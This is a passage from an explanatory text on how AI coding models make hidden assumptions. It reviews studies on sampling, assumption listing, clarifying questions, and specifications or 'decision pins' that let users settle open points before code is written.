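Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating 300 programs for each of the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391. That is about a dollar per task, which may be acceptable for one important function, but these are short exercises, and repeating an agent's work on a whole application would cost far more. Repetition also reveals only the interpretations that the model is likely to write, so it can't reveal the one the user has in mind if the model never writes it.

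#### Raising the temperature

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how often a model outputs less likely tokens. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 99 and 1 percent at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.8 reduces the rarer token's probability to about 0.3 percent. Even at a temperature of 1, the chance that at least one of ten programs contains the rarer token is less than 10 percent.

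A higher temperature helps slightly. Richter and Papadakis varied it for GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP tasks, before they were rewritten to be vaguer. The share of tasks with a single wrong behaviour fell from 15.1 percent at a temperature of 0.2 to 11.1 percent at 0.8 and 10.3 percent at 1.0. They didn't repeat this on the rewritten tasks, where the effect could differ. Chat applications usually don't let users change the temperature.

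#### Trying another model

Programs written by different models conflict more often than programs written by one model in repeated attempts. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* compared programs in pairs and counted a pair as conflicting if their results differed on at least one test. On 164 tasks that the researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, 31.4 percent of pairs from GPT-4 conflicted, compared with 57.3 percent of pairs drawn from five models.

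Most of the disagreement between models had little to do with ambiguity, though, because 51.0 percent of pairs also conflicted on the original, clear versions of the tasks. Many of these conflicts must come from broken code, since one of the five models, CodeLlama, solved only about 6 percent of the clear tasks. A user who compares programs from two models should therefore check whether the request permits both results where they differ.

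Agreement between models isn't reassuring either, because their programs fail on the same inputs more often than chance predicts. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and checked whether the solutions failed on the same inputs. If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests, they should share 0.9 failures on average by chance. With the average excess the researchers found on ordinary inputs, they would share about 2.3. The excess was larger on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

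Using different models reduced the overlap in mistakes somewhat. Changing the style of the prompt, such as asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Nogueira and colleagues measured shared mistakes rather than shared assumptions, because each problem had a precise description and one correct behaviour. But models that make the same mistakes on clear problems could easily make the same choices on unclear ones. The mistakes also cluster on the unusual inputs that users often leave out of their requests.

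### Asking for a list of assumptions

Wu's AssumptionMiner prompts a model with the request and the finished program. The model must first list every decision in the code that the request doesn't require, with a realistic alternative for each. It must then turn the list into records that give each assumption's category, description, reason, alternatives and severity rating. The tool links each record to the lines of code that the assumption affects.

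The wording of the prompt matters. In a preliminary test on 30 tasks, a plain request to list the assumptions got an F1 score of 0.41, and the two-part prompt got 0.59. Asking the model what questions it would have raised before coding got 0.37, because the model produced hypothetical questions instead of identifying choices in the code.

F1 combines two kinds of success. *Precision*, P, is the share of listed assumptions that match a reference list, and *recall*, R, is the share of the reference list that the model found. Their combined score is

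F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A model can get perfect recall by listing every assumption imaginable, or high precision by listing only one obvious one, but a high F1 requires both.

Wu's best result with openly available models came from combining the lists of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Precision was 0.810, recall 0.823, and F1 0.816. About 557 of the 689 assumptions listed for 180 programs matched the reference list, and about 120 of the 676 reference assumptions were missing.

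These matches required only the right category. For example, the reference list for the two-number function might say that the code returns an empty list when no pair exists. If the model instead reports that the code stops at the first pair, the answer counts as correct because Wu classes both as error policy. When Wu also required the description to name the same decision, F1 fell to 0.66, meaning about a third of the reference assumptions were missing. The 0.66 is also approximate, because a program matched the descriptions by measuring how similar they were in meaning, and it agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 test pairs.

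The combined method is also limited to one assumption per category for each program. For the two-number function, it can report that the search stops at the first pair or that the code returns an empty list, but not both. A user in an ordinary chat can avoid this by asking for a list of every decision, even if several fall into the same category.

GPT-4o wrote the reference lists, so its score of 0.884 may partly reflect agreement with itself. No model loses points for missing an assumption that GPT-4o also missed. All these models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

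When a model lists the assumptions in its code, it can miss real ones and invent others, so both errors are worth checking for. In one program, the line `users = {}` kept users only in memory, so they would be lost when the program stopped. The model left this off its list, perhaps because the line has no explicit reference to storage. In another program, the model reported that login tokens expired after an hour, although the code had no expiry. The second mistake is more dangerous, because a user who wants tokens to expire would read the list and believe that they do. Asking the model to quote the line behind each assumption makes invented entries easier to catch.

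#### Changing an assumption afterwards

A user who disagrees with a listed assumption can choose an alternative, and AssumptionMiner then rewrites only the lines linked to that assumption. Wu tested this with GPT-4o by changing one assumption in each of the 180 programs. AssumptionMiner made smaller edits than any other method, but only 83.3 percent of the resulting programs were valid Python. When GPT-4o instead received the whole program and made the change directly, every result was valid, and the edits were only about a quarter larger.

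Most of the failures came from changes that affected code elsewhere. In Wu's login example, the user replaces MD5, a weak method of scrambling passwords, with a stronger one called bcrypt. The tool rewrites the lines that scramble the password but leaves the lines that reject a wrong one. With MD5, a typical check scrambles the typed password and compares the result with the stored version. This doesn't work with bcrypt, which adds random data each time, so the same password gives different results. If the old comparison stays, the program will reject correct passwords.

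That program would still be valid Python. Wu checked only whether the revised code compiled, not whether it did what the user asked, so fewer than 83.3 percent may have worked. For a small program, it is safer to show the model all the code when it makes the change and then rerun the tests.

### A procedure to follow

These checks work better together, because a list of open points suggests what to test and a test shows what the code does. For example, a shop owner might ask for a program that finds customers who haven't bought anything recently, in order to offer them a discount.

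1. **Review the request without the code.** Open a new conversation, paste in only the request, and ask what it leaves open. Ask for two plausible readings of each point and an input that would give different results. The model might ask how long "recently" is, whether a refunded order counts as a purchase, and whether to include people who registered but never bought anything.
2. **List the decisions in the code.** Give the model the request and the program, and ask for every decision that the request doesn't require. For each one, ask for the line of code and a realistic alternative. This can turn up choices that the first list missed, such as a rule that skips customers with no phone number.
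3. **Cross out what doesn't matter.** The owner may not care how the program sorts the names. Points that affect money, stored data or who can see what should stay on the list.
4. **Test the rest.** Write down the result you want before running the code. For refunds, make up a customer whose only order was last week and was refunded, and see whether the program includes them.
5. **Correct the code and keep the tests.** Let the model see the whole program when it makes a change, then run all the saved inputs again. Mitsui calls such a record, with the open point, the input and the chosen result, a *decision pin*.

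The inputs suggested in the first step don't always separate the two readings. In Mitsui's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5's inputs did so on 31 of the 40 tasks, and GPT-5.5's on 36. Mitsui then had the models write two small programs that differed only on the open point and run both on the suggested input. If the results matched, the model had to try again. With this extra step, both models succeeded on 37 tasks. A user can ask for the same check when it isn't clear that an input would reveal the difference.

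Testing a program with a single input can also mislead. One of Mitsui's tasks left open whether to report an error for negative numbers. Four programs had no code for negative numbers and crashed on the one used in Mitsui's check. The check counted these crashes as decisions to report an error. Trying a second input or reading the error message would help catch this mistake.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure with users, and nearly all the evidence for its parts comes from short, self-contained functions. The procedure will probably work less well on an application with dozens of files, where one decision can depend on another. It also won't reveal much about colours or timing, because its checks compare results rather than what appears on the screen.

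Even for a small program, both lists can omit something that only the user knows. The shop may have trade customers who place one large order every January. If the program treats anyone who hasn't bought for 90 days as inactive, it will offer all of them a discount in May. A model might well ask how many days to use, and the owner might answer 90 without thinking of the trade customers.

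## When to ask and when to let the model choose

A *clarifying question* is one the model asks the user before it settles an open point. It helps only if the model would otherwise have chosen wrongly and the user's answer is better than the model's guess. The shop owner who answered "90" spent time on a question and still got the wrong program. Since every question takes the user's time, there is a serious case for letting the model choose and carry on.

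### The case for letting the model choose

Most open points make no difference to the user. The shop's program has to store each customer's last order date somewhere and print the names in some order, and a question about either would probably annoy the owner. One of Mitsui's short requests leaves about seven points open, and a model that asked about all of them would need about seven answers before it wrote a function. Some of the answers may be in the user's files, where an agent can look them up.

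Models that ask freely also ask poor questions. Stoisser and colleagues let agents ask one question before starting a data task, and tried a prompt that encouraged asking. On tasks with complete instructions, 88 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions about which column to predict were really about style. When the tasks concerned the scoring rule, 85 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's questions were outside the permitted scope, such as requests for modelling advice. People who get many questions like these may stop thinking about their answers, like the programmer who just clicked yes to some of Aporia's questions.

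Models also often do what the user wanted without being told. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements that annotators considered important for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, then checked whether the outputs of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B met the other half. In 41.1 percent of cases, the outputs met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. This standard is strict, since meeting a requirement nine times out of ten would count as a failure. The models met it for 65.2 percent of the unstated requirements that came from developers' existing prompts.

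Stating every requirement can also hurt performance, which fell by up to 19 percent as Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt. They got better results with methods that adjusted how to state the requirements or which ones to state, and selecting which ones to state also made the prompts 43 percent shorter. A model that asked about every open point and added each answer to its instructions could likewise begin to miss requirements it would otherwise have met.

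None of these tasks involved writing a program, though. The models met 70.7 percent of unstated requirements about format but only 22.9 percent of conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about bad weather. Many hidden assumptions in code also concern special situations, like a tie or an empty list, so the models' success rate on code may be closer to the lower figure.

When a model happens to guess an unstated requirement correctly, the result is also less stable than if the user had stated it. When the researchers switched to another version of the same model, results for 5.9 percent of the unstated requirements got worse by more than 20 percent, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Results for unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt. A finished program doesn't change when a company updates its model, but a user who later asks for a new feature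 may get code that handles refunds or ties differently.

### When a vaguer prompt works better

Less detail can even lead to more correct code. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) edited the tasks in two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, but kept the tests the same. They gave ten models both the original and edited versions. HumanEval describes each task in a few lines, while LiveCodeBench uses competition problems with a long description, limits on the inputs, a required format and worked examples.

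| Edit to the prompt | Average change on HumanEval | Average change on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one constraint | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Replace precise words with vaguer ones | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Add typing and formatting errors | −1.5 points | −0.4 points |

The average changes for LiveCodeBench are small because about as many programs went from failing to passing as from passing to failing. One problem asked for the shortest journey that visits every city on a road network without loops. The right method is to double the total length of the roads and subtract the longest route between any two cities. A model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 14 for an example whose answer was 11. After the researchers deleted a line saying that roads could be up to a billion units long, the model used the right method. They suggest that the model had associated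 the large number with a different solution.

Akli and colleagues report that 47 problems improved consistently, meaning that an edit helped at least two models and harmed none. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 90 problems would have improved for two or more models if each model's improvements had fallen on the problems at random. The researchers found 96, and got to 47 by leaving out those that became worse for another model. One of the strongest models, GPT-5-mini, lost more than the average, with its LiveCodeBench score falling by 4 points when a constraint was missing.

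The results support leaving out irrelevant detail, but not leaving decisions open. The line deleted from the road problem did not affect which answer was correct. Removing a constraint does much more harm in short HumanEval tasks, and a typical chatbot request is closer to those than to a competition problem with worked examples.

Onagh and Nayebi's experiment suggests that more detail helps, at least if it is the right kind, since only the longer of their two templates reduced failures much. Even with that template, programs failed an average of 11.4 of the 33 hidden tests, and only one of 24 passed them all. The longer template's advantage was clear in a simple comparison of the groups, but it was not statistically significant in a model that controlled for the task and corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205).

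The longer template changed people's confidence too. Without a template, participants overestimated the share of tests their program would pass by about 23 percentage points, but with the longer one they underestimated it by about 22. They may have noticed, while filling it in, how many ways there were to go wrong.

Programs did better when the specification listed properties that must always hold or behaviour the program must avoid, and worse when it listed acceptance criteria. The result for acceptance criteria may reflect which template people used, since the longer template, as printed in the paper, had no heading for them. It therefore doesn't show that acceptance criteria do harm.

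### How much the answers help

The case for asking is strongest when a job is large and the request leaves out a lot. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 software projects based on real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The agent read an incomplete request and the project files, then questioned a simulated client until it decided it knew enough. It then had to build the software without further contact.

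For the implementation score, a project counted as a success only if it passed every acceptance test. The clarification score came from a separate run, started from the same conversation, in which the agent answered questions about what the client wanted. Partial answers received half credit.

| Model | Implementation score | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
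| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

With 100 projects, differences of a few points between models could be due to chance. The effect of the client's answers is far too large for that. The researchers measured it on two of the cheaper models:

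| | No contact with the client | Questions before coding | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole projects | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, individual requirements | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, whole projects | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, individual requirements | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

Even without any answers, both models met more than a third of the individual requirements. But they almost never met all of a project's requirements, because a project had about five and one wrong guess was enough to fail it. Relying on defaults that are usually right can therefore work poorly for a whole application.

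The gain probably overstates how much asking questions would help in ordinary use. Some of the missing information was about how to start the software and format its output. Without it, an agent could build something useful that the tests couldn't run properly. The simulated client also knew the complete requirements, while real clients forget things and contradict themselves. And unlike with real clients, a second model checked the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them. It sent back the replies to 561 of 4,418 questions, and 46 percent of those went from wrong to right.

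The agents also stopped asking too soon. In typical conversations, they obtained only 34 to 54 percent of the initially hidden requirements in full, depending on the model. And an answer doesn't guarantee correct code. For 6 to 8 percent of all requirements, the agent described the requirement correctly in one run but failed its tests in the other. If the client had stated the requirement, the agent had dropped it rather than made a hidden assumption, and another question wouldn't have helped.

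A single answer can be enough when only one important point is open. In Stoisser and colleagues' two-column tasks, GPT-5.4 predicted the intended column in 27 percent of runs when it couldn't ask a question and in 71 percent when it could. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure rose from 26 to 88 percent. These are best-case results, because another model answered the questions, always truthfully and at once.

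*SWE-Clar* instructed its agents to clarify the important details. Agents do worse when they have to recognise for themselves that they need to ask. Trinh, Luu and colleagues tested this with HiL-Bench, a benchmark that gives coding agents incomplete problems and a tool for asking a human. Agents solved 80 to 90 percent of the problems in at least one of three attempts when they had full information, but the best solved only about 30 percent with partial information and the tool.

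One remedy is to have a separate agent check for missing information. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real software issues with missing details. The system with the separate agent resolved 69.4 percent of the issues, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent.

### Asking about the right points

Research on the problem goes back at least to *ClarifyGPT* (2023), a method for detecting ambiguous requests and asking about them. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) extended this research to agents that repair software. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, then measured which questions models ask. They deleted information from 419 competition problems, leaving one to three gaps in each. In one problem, the program must compute "the square of A + B". If A is 2 and B is 3, the answer is 25 if the program squares the sum and 7 if it squares only A.

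Most of the models, which were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked too few questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem, but needed about 1.65 to fill every gap. It asked slightly fewer with its reasoning mode on. When a problem had two gaps, no model asked about both in more than 8 percent of cases.

Whether the models asked also depended on the kind of rule that was missing. Three of the models asked about every missing rule for numerical precision, but none asked about more than 12.5 percent of missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. Users are also likely to miss ties when they test a program, so they can't rely on either the model's questions or their own tests to reveal a missing tie-breaking rule.

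Asking more questions doesn't always help, because a model can ask about the wrong thing. In an example from *ClarEval*, a user wants a program to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and how to handle their ID numbers, and took three turns to ask about the order.

A later method, described by Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tests whether a question matters before asking it:

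1. The model lists possible questions and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that have nothing to do with the program's behaviour or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that follow the first answer and three that follow the second.
4. It runs all six on the same inputs, at least seven of them. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, two or more programs in each group agree on a result and the two groups' results differ.
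5. It asks the remaining questions one at a time, and skips any that an earlier answer has made unnecessary.

This method makes the model write programs for both answers to a question. *ClarifyGPT* instead asks when sample programs disagree, so it misses any choice they all share. For the square of A + B, the two groups of programs would give different outputs for the inputs 2 and 3, so the method would keep the question. It would drop a question about variable names, which don't affect the output.

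The researchers tested it on the *ClarifyCodeBench* problems with newer models and a limit of five questions. They measured the share of gaps that a model asked about and the share of its questions that were about a gap. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5 and the average over GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5-mini.

| | Gaps found | Questions about a gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ordinary prompt | 15% | 59% |
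| GPT-5.5, CONTRA | 37% | 50% |
| Average, ordinary prompt | 19% | 42% |
| Average, separate agent as in *Ask or Assume?* | 24% | 33% |
| Average, CONTRA | 38% | 45% |

Even with the best method, models missed most of the gaps, and more than half of their questions counted as unnecessary. Some of those questions may have been reasonable, because the benchmark gave credit only for questions about points the researchers had deleted. The test in step 4 shows that an answer changes the program, but not that the user cares. For example, the order of the names in the shop's list would pass, although the owner may be happy with either order.

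### Early or late

A coding agent can work for an hour or more, so it also has to decide when to ask. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it after the agent had done 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the usual number of steps. The agents couldn't ask, so the results show how much an answer helps at each point, not whether the agent would have asked for it. The table gives the chance of at least one success in three attempts. "Goal" means what to deliver, and "input" means which data to use.

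| Task and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Using online tools, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Repairing code, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Repairing code, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In the tool tasks, an answer about the goal lost nearly all its value by the halfway point. In code repair, even an answer 90 percent of the way through was better than none, although the paper's summary says that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The difference may arise because an agent can still edit code it has written but can't take back a message it has sent. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, and some early answers did better than complete instructions, so small differences mean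 little.

Li and colleagues also found that agents do better when they ask questions early. When agents could alternate between asking and coding, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 26 percent of the projects instead of 49 percent, and GLM-5.3 Flash completed 13 percent instead of 39 percent. The researchers suggest that the agents may have confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. Both models still did much better than with no answers.

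However, users can't always answer early. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, clients revealed an average of 69 percent of their later requirements in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. Some people don't know what they want until they see a first version. It makes sense to ask about a program's purpose before coding starts, and to leave questions such as the colour of a button until the user has a version to look at.

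### What a question has to save

The decision can be put as a simple sum. Let p be the chance that the model's guess is wrong, L the time a wrong guess would cost and c the time it takes to answer a question. Asking saves time on average if

pL > c.

As an invented example, suppose a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes and a question takes one. If the guess has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, guessing wastes 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average, so the question is worth asking. If the chance is 2 percent, guessing wastes only 0.6 minutes on average, so asking would take longer. Guessing and asking take the same time on average when the chance is about 3.3 percent.

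Questions also add up. Seven questions about points with a 2 percent risk each would take seven minutes and save 4.2 on average.

The model has a third option, which is to go ahead and state its assumption. The shop's program might come with the note "I counted customers as inactive after 90 days". The user doesn't have to stop and reply, and can correct a wrong guess early. Suppose the note takes ten seconds to read and a wrong guess takes five minutes to fix if the user catches it there. The average cost then depends on how often the user catches it:

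| What the model does | 20% chance of a wrong guess | 2% chance of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses silently | 6.0 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Asks first | 1.0 minute | 1.0 minute |
| States the assumption, and the user catches 3 in 10 wrong guesses | 4.7 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| States the assumption, and the user catches 9 in 10 | 1.7 minutes | 0.3 minutes |

A note is the best choice when the risk is low and the user reads it carefully, but it is a poor substitute for a question when the risk is high. In practice, users may read only about three notes in ten, since the developers Kumar and colleagues watched reviewed the agent's explanation after only 31 percent of code changes. Reading the note isn't always enough either, as when Virk and Liu's participants accepted the narrow interpretation of "reasonable ranges".

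The calculation overstates the benefit of asking because it assumes that the user always gives the right answer. The shop owner's "90" shows how that assumption can fail. A better question would include the consequence, such as "Should a customer who orders once a year get the discount?" None of these studies compared asking questions with stating assumptions on the same tasks, so it is still unclear which works better in practice.

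### Why the chance of a wrong guess is hard to know

The sum needs a value for p, and the model's confidence can't serve as that value because it can be high for a choice the user would reject. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, therefore treats uncertainty about what the user wants separately from uncertainty in the model's predictions. The method is for agents that call outside tools. The open decisions there are the settings of each tool, and their possible values are known, but a request for a whole program has no such list.

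Another approach is to have the model estimate how much the request leaves open. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tells the agent to rate this from 0 to 1 and to ask the user once the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference and the agent "would be guessing on their behalf". To give that rating, the agent has to judge whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option, which it doesn't know.

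Changing the instructions doesn't solve the problem either. Stoisser and colleagues tested one prompt that encouraged questions and one that discouraged them. With the discouraging prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94 percent of the tasks with an ambiguous column and in none of the clear ones, which is close to ideal. But with the same prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked when the scoring rule was missing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked 5 percent of the time. The encouraging prompt led to more questions on unclear tasks but also many unnecessary ones on clear tasks. No model did well on both kinds of task with either prompt.

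Published error rates are a poor guide to how risky guessing will be on the next request. Benchmark designers delete information because it matters, so their tasks make guessing look riskier than it usually is. An average like Yang and colleagues' 41.1 percent combines requirements that models nearly always meet with others they nearly always miss. A user's own experience makes guessing look safer than it is, because it leaves out the wrong guesses they didn't notice.

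The consequences of a wrong guess are often easier to judge. If the balloon is the wrong colour, the teacher can fix it at any time with one message, but the shop's owner can't take back a discount that the program has emailed to every trade customer. If that mistake would take two eight-hour days of phone calls and apologies to sort out, a one-minute question would be worth asking even if the chance of a wrong guess were only slightly more than one in a thousand.

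## Settling decisions in a readable form before the code

A clarifying question covers one open point, which the model has to identify first. A model can also describe its interpretation of the whole request in a diagram, form or plan, which the user can correct before the model writes any code. The shop owner who answered "90" without thinking of the trade customers might have remembered them on reading "Every customer with no order in the last 90 days gets the discount". This helps only if the description includes the decision, the owner reads it, and the code follows it.

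### Diagrams

SimStep, the tool that Kaputa and colleagues built for teachers, goes through four diagrams before it writes a simulation. The teacher can add, remove or rename anything in them. For the buoyancy lesson, the steps are roughly these:

1. The teacher pastes in a passage from a textbook. The model turns it into a concept graph, in which arrows connect quantities such as weight and density. In the paper's example, the first version links the buoyant force directly to the object's mass. The teacher deletes that link and adds the fluid's density and the displaced volume, which gives the correct equation, B = ρVg.
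2. The teacher chooses a setting, such as hot-air balloons. The model renames the quantities to suit it and keeps the arrows. The result is the scenario graph.
3. The teacher chooses a learning goal, such as explaining why heating the air lifts the balloon. The model removes everything the goal doesn't need, which leaves the learning goal graph.
4. The model adds controls, such as a temperature slider, and shows what each one affects. It then writes the code from this interaction graph.

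The first diagram can settle the most important decision for the lesson, whether the balloon's motion depends on a balance of forces, because the teacher can see it there. The slider's range and the animation's speed can stay open until the model writes the code. Kaputa and colleagues list both among the details the model may fill in wrongly at that last step.

SimStep therefore also works backwards from the code. The teacher selects an element of the interaction graph, such as the slider, and the model lists the assumptions about it in the code. If the list shows a maximum of 100 °C, the teacher can change the text to 120, and the model changes the code to match. To change how an object looks, the teacher can circle it on the page and sketch the new appearance.

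The teacher has to select the slider first, though, and has no reason to open its list without suspecting a problem. Kaputa and colleagues intend the reverse step only for details that cause incorrect behaviour. A model also writes the list from the code, so the list could omit or invent assumptions, as those in Wu's experiments did.

Eleven educators tried SimStep, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a 15-minute demonstration, each made and corrected at least one simulation. They rated the workload at 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 6. They said the early steps took little mental effort, but correcting the simulation's behaviour at the code stage took more. Most made corrections by typing in the chat, and one struggled at first to describe what was wrong. Some participants felt lost at this stage, so the researchers later added a feature that moves the controls automatically and asks the teacher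 whether the result is as expected.

This fits the idea that people find it easier to correct a diagram than a finished program. The evidence is weak because there was no comparison group and nobody counted how many assumptions the teachers noticed. The code stage may also have been harder simply because things broke there.

Each diagram is another translation that the model can get wrong. A learning design student scored the diagrams for 13 simulations on how closely they followed the previous step and the user's choices. Concept graphs averaged 8.50 out of 10, and scenario graphs averaged 6.65. A teacher who checks the physics in the first diagram still has to check the second.

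*Athena* (Beason, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses similar stages for phone apps. Its tool makes a map of the screens, a list of the data the app stores and an outline of each screen. In the paper's example, the developer notices that the map has no sign-up screen and the data list has no billing addresses. Nine of the 12 developers who tried the tool preferred it to an ordinary chatbot for making prototypes. The study measured what they built and which tool they preferred, so it doesn't show whether they caught more hidden assumptions.

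LegoUI, by Zhou and colleagues, deals with hidden assumptions more directly by breaking the design of a web page into short statements and labeling each one as coming from the prompt, the model or the user. In the paper's example, the model adds that the logo should use strong contrast. The user wants the page to focus on its articles, so she rejects that statement before the model writes the page.

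Fifteen people compared LegoUI with Claude's chat and Bolt, and gave LegoUI the highest ratings for control. They could easily judge whether a page should have a button or a filter, but found it harder to judge, from text alone, statements about how the page would behave or how one part would affect another. One participant rejected several of the model's items and added two others, but the "Continue reading" links on the resulting page still all led to the same placeholder.

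### A specification with named properties

The system that Gathani and colleagues built for what-if questions first has a model fill in a specification, which works much like a form. An ordinary program, called a compiler, then turns the form into an interactive page. For the question about advertising in Division B, the main entries would be:

| Property | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Division B, weeks with fewer than 15,000 affiliate impressions |
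| Outcome | Weekly sales |
| Inputs to change | Paid views and Google impressions |
| Objective | Sales above $950,000 |
| Type of analysis | Finding the inputs that reach a target |

Filling in the form can expose an ambiguity that is easy to miss in the question. The 15,000 limit could be part of the scope, describing which past weeks to learn from, or a constraint on what the company may do in future. Gathani and colleagues treat it as scope when they discuss this question, but as a constraint in a later example with the same wording. A manager who knows what the limit is for could check that it is under the right entry.

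The compiler follows the same rules every time. It checks that the form is valid, fills in defaults for missing entries, selects the data within the scope, trains the predictive model on that data and draws the chart for the type of analysis. GPT-5's program had trained its predictive model on every week in Division B. With the compiler, that can't happen if the scope entry is right, because it always selects the data before training the model.

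Other decisions move from the model to the compiler. GPT-5 had to choose how far to search for a solution and in what steps, because the question specified neither. The compiler also needs a range and a step size. If the form doesn't include them, the compiler uses defaults chosen by its designers, just as a web browser gives a slider a maximum of 100 when the page doesn't set one. The designers can test a default and describe it in a manual, which nobody can do for a choice that a model makes afresh each time. But a manager who doesn't know about the default is in the same position as before, and a default that doesn't suit the data will be wrong for everyone who relies on it.

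The form can also show a choice that the user doesn't recognise as one. It includes the kind of predictive model, such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Gathani and colleagues note that a different kind would be equally valid for one of their examples, but a marketing manager would probably skip over the name.

To test how well models fill in the form, the researchers gave 405 questions to GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 1,215 specifications, 637 (52.42 percent) matched the researchers' reading of the question. The researchers had already helped the models by correcting the type of analysis wherever a model had misidentified it. Of the 578 incorrect specifications, 58 wouldn't run and 520 ran but misrepresented the question.

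So the form makes some misunderstandings much easier to find, though it doesn't make a model understand the question better. One question was about increasing a score by 0.5, but the specification set the score to 0.5. Another was about the most important factors, but the specification had −5 instead of 5 as the number to return, which produced a normal-looking ranking of the least important ones. Both are dropped requirements, and in each case a reader could find the single wrong entry by comparing the specification with the question. The researchers also counted a hidden assumption as an error if the model's choice differed from their own reading, so the 52.42 percent covers both kinds of fault.

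The researchers then tried to repair the 578 incorrect specifications. A person identified the type of error, and the model that made it received a description of the error, instructions for fixing it and two or three corrected examples. This raised the share of correct specifications from 52.42 to 80.42 percent.

A person had to judge the specifications because models did so unreliably. Models were right 64 percent of the time when they only had to say whether a specification contained an error. When they had to name the type of error, they reported errors 3 to 23 times as often as people did. Those people were researchers with a reference reading to compare against, and nobody has tested whether a manager could do the same.

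Repairs also introduced new errors. One question asked what would happen if customers with a single product had more, while all other customers stayed in the data. During the repair, the model moved the single-product condition into the scope, which removed the other customers from the analysis. A user who asks for one correction should therefore compare the whole form before and after.

### Decision pins

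In the earlier request for a function that computes a sphere's volume, a user can approve the entry "negative radius: not allowed" without thinking about what it means in practice. Mitsui proposes a record called a decision pin, which instead shows the user a result to choose.

First, the model lists what the request leaves open, and one of the points is what to do with a negative radius. It then writes two short programs that should differ only on that point:

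```python
import math

def volume_a(r):
    if r < 0:
        raise ValueError("radius cannot be negative")
    return 4 / 3 * math.pi * r ** 3

def volume_b(r):
    return 4 / 3 * math.pi * r ** 3
```

Next, it looks for a separating input by running both programs:

| Radius | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 179.59 | 179.59 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | Error | −33.51 |

The two readings give different results only for the last input. The user now sees that a radius of −2 can give either an error or −33.51, and picks one. Most people would want the error, but an engineer who uses negative radii to represent holes might prefer −33.51, because adding up the volumes would then subtract the holes.

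If the user picks the error, the pin records the open point (how to treat a negative radius), the input (−2) and the result (an error). The model receives this record as an instruction when it writes the real function. Anyone can then run the function on −2 to check that it gives an error.

The same approach could suit the teacher, who doesn't need to read an equation to answer "With the slider at 20 °C, should the balloon stay on the ground or rise a little?" Mitsui tested only short functions, though. Pins are harder to use for a colour or a layout, where there is often no single result to compare.

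Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in 37 of 40 tasks, but this slightly overstates how well the method works, because an input can separate two programs for the wrong reason. In one task, the results differed only because one of the reference programs had a bug. Mitsui counts 34 usable pins from Claude and 36 from GPT-5.5 that captured the intended decision.

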